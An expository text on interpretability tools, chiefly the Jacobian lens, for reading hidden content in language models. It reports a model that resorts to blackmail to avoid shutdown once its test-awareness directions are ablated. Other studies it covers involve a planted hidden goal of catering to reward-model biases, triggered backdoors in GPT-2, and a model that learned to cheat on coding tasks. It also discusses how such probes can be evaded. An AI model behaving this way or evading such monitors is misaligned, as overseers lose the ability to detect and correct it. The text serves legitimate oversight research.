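Another option is to ask the model. Lindsey added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials, so the true rate could be up to about 3 percent. A positive report is therefore fairly good evidence, but a denial is weak evidence because the model failed to identify about four out of five injections. A model trained to conceal a goal could also give false answers.

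### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic. It lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to produce, now or later in the text, and doesn't need a separate direction for each suspected topic.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. The method averages it over 1,000 prompts and over every pair of tokens in which $s$ is the same as $t$ or comes later. With $L$ for the final layer, this gives

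$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s \ge t}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own unembedding $W_U$ then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. Averaging keeps only effects that hold across many contexts. For example, a direction for "enemy" might promote "France" in a text about Napoleon but not in most other texts. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers. It works well near the output but gives mostly noise in earlier layers.

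Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the lens switched to the rest of "crookedly".

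The lens can also identify content that the model uses. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider". Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, replacements like this changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer as intended 70 percent of the time.

A word appearing in the lens doesn't show that the model is pursuing that topic, though. Mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, made it appear in the lens on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly.

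The researchers also gave the model two hidden tasks at once. Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict (46 percent, against 53 percent in a control). A concept and a calculation rarely appeared together (9 percent, against 29 percent). The correct result of the calculation appeared at least once in 95 percent of trials without the concept, but in only 72 percent with it. So the calculation competed with the other content, although this was not visible in the sentence the model copied.

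### What lies outside the lens

The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, which would be more than enough to reconstruct any activation if all were used at once. But only about 25 seem to be meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that such a small set can reproduce. This component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

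The learned features found in the model's activity outside the J-space mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, so the other 90 percent of the variance isn't necessarily hidden reasoning. Variance is also a poor measure of computation, and the J-space had an effect out of proportion to its share. In one test, the model had to name something from a category. Replacing only the J-space part of a concept, which held 6 to 7 percent of its variance, put the new concept among the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for replacing the rest.

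But the lens can miss useful computation. The researchers asked the model to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the width, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where it broke lines.

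Someone using the lens to check whether the model was counting characters would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might escape detection in the same way. The lens is also uninformative in roughly the first third of the layers, and it's unclear whether those layers lack such content or the lens can't read it.

The lens's vocabulary causes further gaps. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it shows up as "black", and some concepts may have no convenient word. The researchers made an extended version with about 12,700 whole words, but someone still has to choose the words in advance. Even a correct reading doesn't show how the model arrived at the content. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) notes that the lens finds variables but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them.

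It is also unclear how widely the method applies. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the results on a much smaller model. The failure could be due to a limit of either the lens or the model.

### Tests where researchers know the answer

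Researchers need models whose hidden content they planted themselves to measure hits and false alarms. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) planted such content in a version of GPT-2 that reasons by feeding its internal states back into itself instead of writing text. The model read short social scenarios and produced an action. Ramjee trained it with an "arming" trigger token, which was meant to start immoral reasoning, and a "release" trigger token, which allowed that reasoning to affect the answer.

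| Triggers in the prompt | Intended reasoning | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The second row matters most because the model's answers look almost normal while it is armed. The last row is evidence that arming changes the model's internal state, because adding the release trigger to an armed prompt usually produces an immoral answer, whereas the release trigger alone does almost nothing.

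Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The main test was to use the same probes to distinguish armed prompts from ordinary ones, since both nearly always get moral answers. Accuracy was 89.4 percent at the first internal reasoning step but fell to 58.3 percent at the sixth, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A probe applied only at the end of the reasoning would have missed most of the difference.

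Ramjee doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate. Because the two groups were the same size, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the first step must add up to 21.2 percent. If they were equal, each would be 10.6 percent. At those rates, if one in 1,000 prompts in actual use were armed, the probe would catch 894 of the 1,000 armed prompts in every million and raise about 106,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more armed prompts.

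The probe could also have learned to recognise traces of the arming trigger instead of immoral reasoning, because the trigger appears on only one side of both the training and the test comparison. Those traces might fade over six steps too. Adding a third, meaningless trigger would help to separate these explanations. If the probe responded to that trigger as well, the 89.4 percent would be weak evidence that the probe detects immoral reasoning.

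A variant of Claude built by Anthropic provides a more realistic test. It had a hidden goal of catering to the biases of reward models, which it did by, for example, adding chocolate to recipes and recommending bottled water. In 2025, Anthropic used it in an auditing game to test whether teams could discover the goal. Some teams had access to the model's internals and others only to its behaviour.

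Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this variant at the start of its responses and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. These words appeared consistently, including on prompts unrelated to the goal, such as "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without the planted goal, neither word appeared on any prompt. With the logit lens, neither word appeared even in the model with the goal.

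This is probably the clearest case where reading finds something that subtraction would miss. The goal shouldn't change the product of 17 and 23, so a score for the answer gives no reason to look for the goal. But the researchers already knew the goal when they chose the two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice those words in lists of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". The absence of false alarms also applies only to those two words on those prompts.

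Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model at several stages of training. It was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat in practice, and finally received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens. These words were almost absent from a clean model and common in the one that had learned to cheat. But they were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating, so the lens may have picked up an association with cheating rather than a plan to cheat on the current prompt.

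### Descriptions in ordinary language

Lists of single words leave a lot to interpretation. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences or answer questions about them. It can express relationships that a list can't, but it can also invent plausible details.

Natural language autoencoders add a way to check the description. One model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction's accuracy measures how much of the activation the text captures, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Because the two models train together, they could develop wording that helps the second model rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader.

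Gurnee and colleagues designed the "oracle lens" to reduce this risk. They train the reconstructor in advance and keep it fixed while the describing model learns. In Claude Haiku 4.5, its descriptions explained an average of 31 percent of the variance, after rescaling to correct for some directions varying much more than others. Natural language autoencoders reconstruct considerably more. The unexplained 69 percent might contain anything, as with the error nodes in attribution graphs. The descriptions can still be much more specific than single words. For example, while the model read a fictional executive's email, one phrase was "expose his affair and".

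The researchers also compared readers by having an AI agent use them to investigate 18 claims about a model's internal state. The agent did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural language autoencoder on four of six transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 with the lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The correct answers came from earlier work with natural language autoencoders, which gave that method an advantage.

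In a separate comparison, an autoencoder-based system flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. A simple score from the Jacobian lens ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85 percent of the time. That figure measures how well the two methods agree. Nobody knows how many of the 198 flags were correct, or how many cases both methods missed.

### What a negative result covers

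Reading can find a process that doesn't affect the output, which ablation would miss if scored on the output. But reading doesn't measure how much computation the process uses. For example, "orange" could rank first in the lens whether a handful of neurons or thousands produced it.

If a reading method finds nothing, the result applies only to the kind of content it can detect, at the layers and tokens where it was applied. A knapsack probe can't find a plan to escape oversight, and the Jacobian lens missed the character count. A subtraction method's remainder would also include most unexpected processes, but mixed in with everything else.

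Using a reader during training can also make it less reliable. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe responded, training could remove the unwanted computation or move the same information to a direction the probe doesn't read, and the probe would stop responding either way.

The two approaches work well together once a reader has found something specific, because ablation can then test whether it affects the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for these words and similar ones.

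### Planting a side task of known size

Researchers could also use planted processes to test the subtraction methods. They might reserve 50 neurons in a network of 1,000 for a side task, such as working out whether a number in the prompt is prime, and train the other 950 on the main task. The side task needs its own training signal, because training would not otherwise favor computing a result that never affects the output. A release trigger like Ramjee's could provide that signal and later let researchers confirm that the side task still runs.

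Suppose a circuit method then assigns 300 neurons to the main task and leaves 700 in the remainder. If the remainder includes 45 of the 50 planted neurons, the method has wrongly assigned the other 5 to the main task, and the remainder is more than 15 times as large as the part of the side task it contains. Repeating the test with 0, 10 and 200 planted neurons would show whether the remainder grows with the side task. If it stayed near 700 each time, its size would be almost useless for detecting a side task.

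Varying how the side task is built would be important, because reserved neurons are easy to count but also unusually easy to separate. A side task that shares neurons with the main task would be more realistic, although a neuron count would no longer describe its size. Researchers could instead compile a side program with a known number of operations into the weights, then continue training so that the program mixes with the rest of the network.

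Nobody seems to have published a calibration like this for the methods that measure shares of a network. *MIB* includes a model with a known circuit for choosing the right name, and Shi and colleagues tested circuits in compiled programs, but in both cases the known part is the computation that performs the task. Ramjee's model and Anthropic's variant of Claude contain planted off-task content, but nobody has established how much of either network that content uses.
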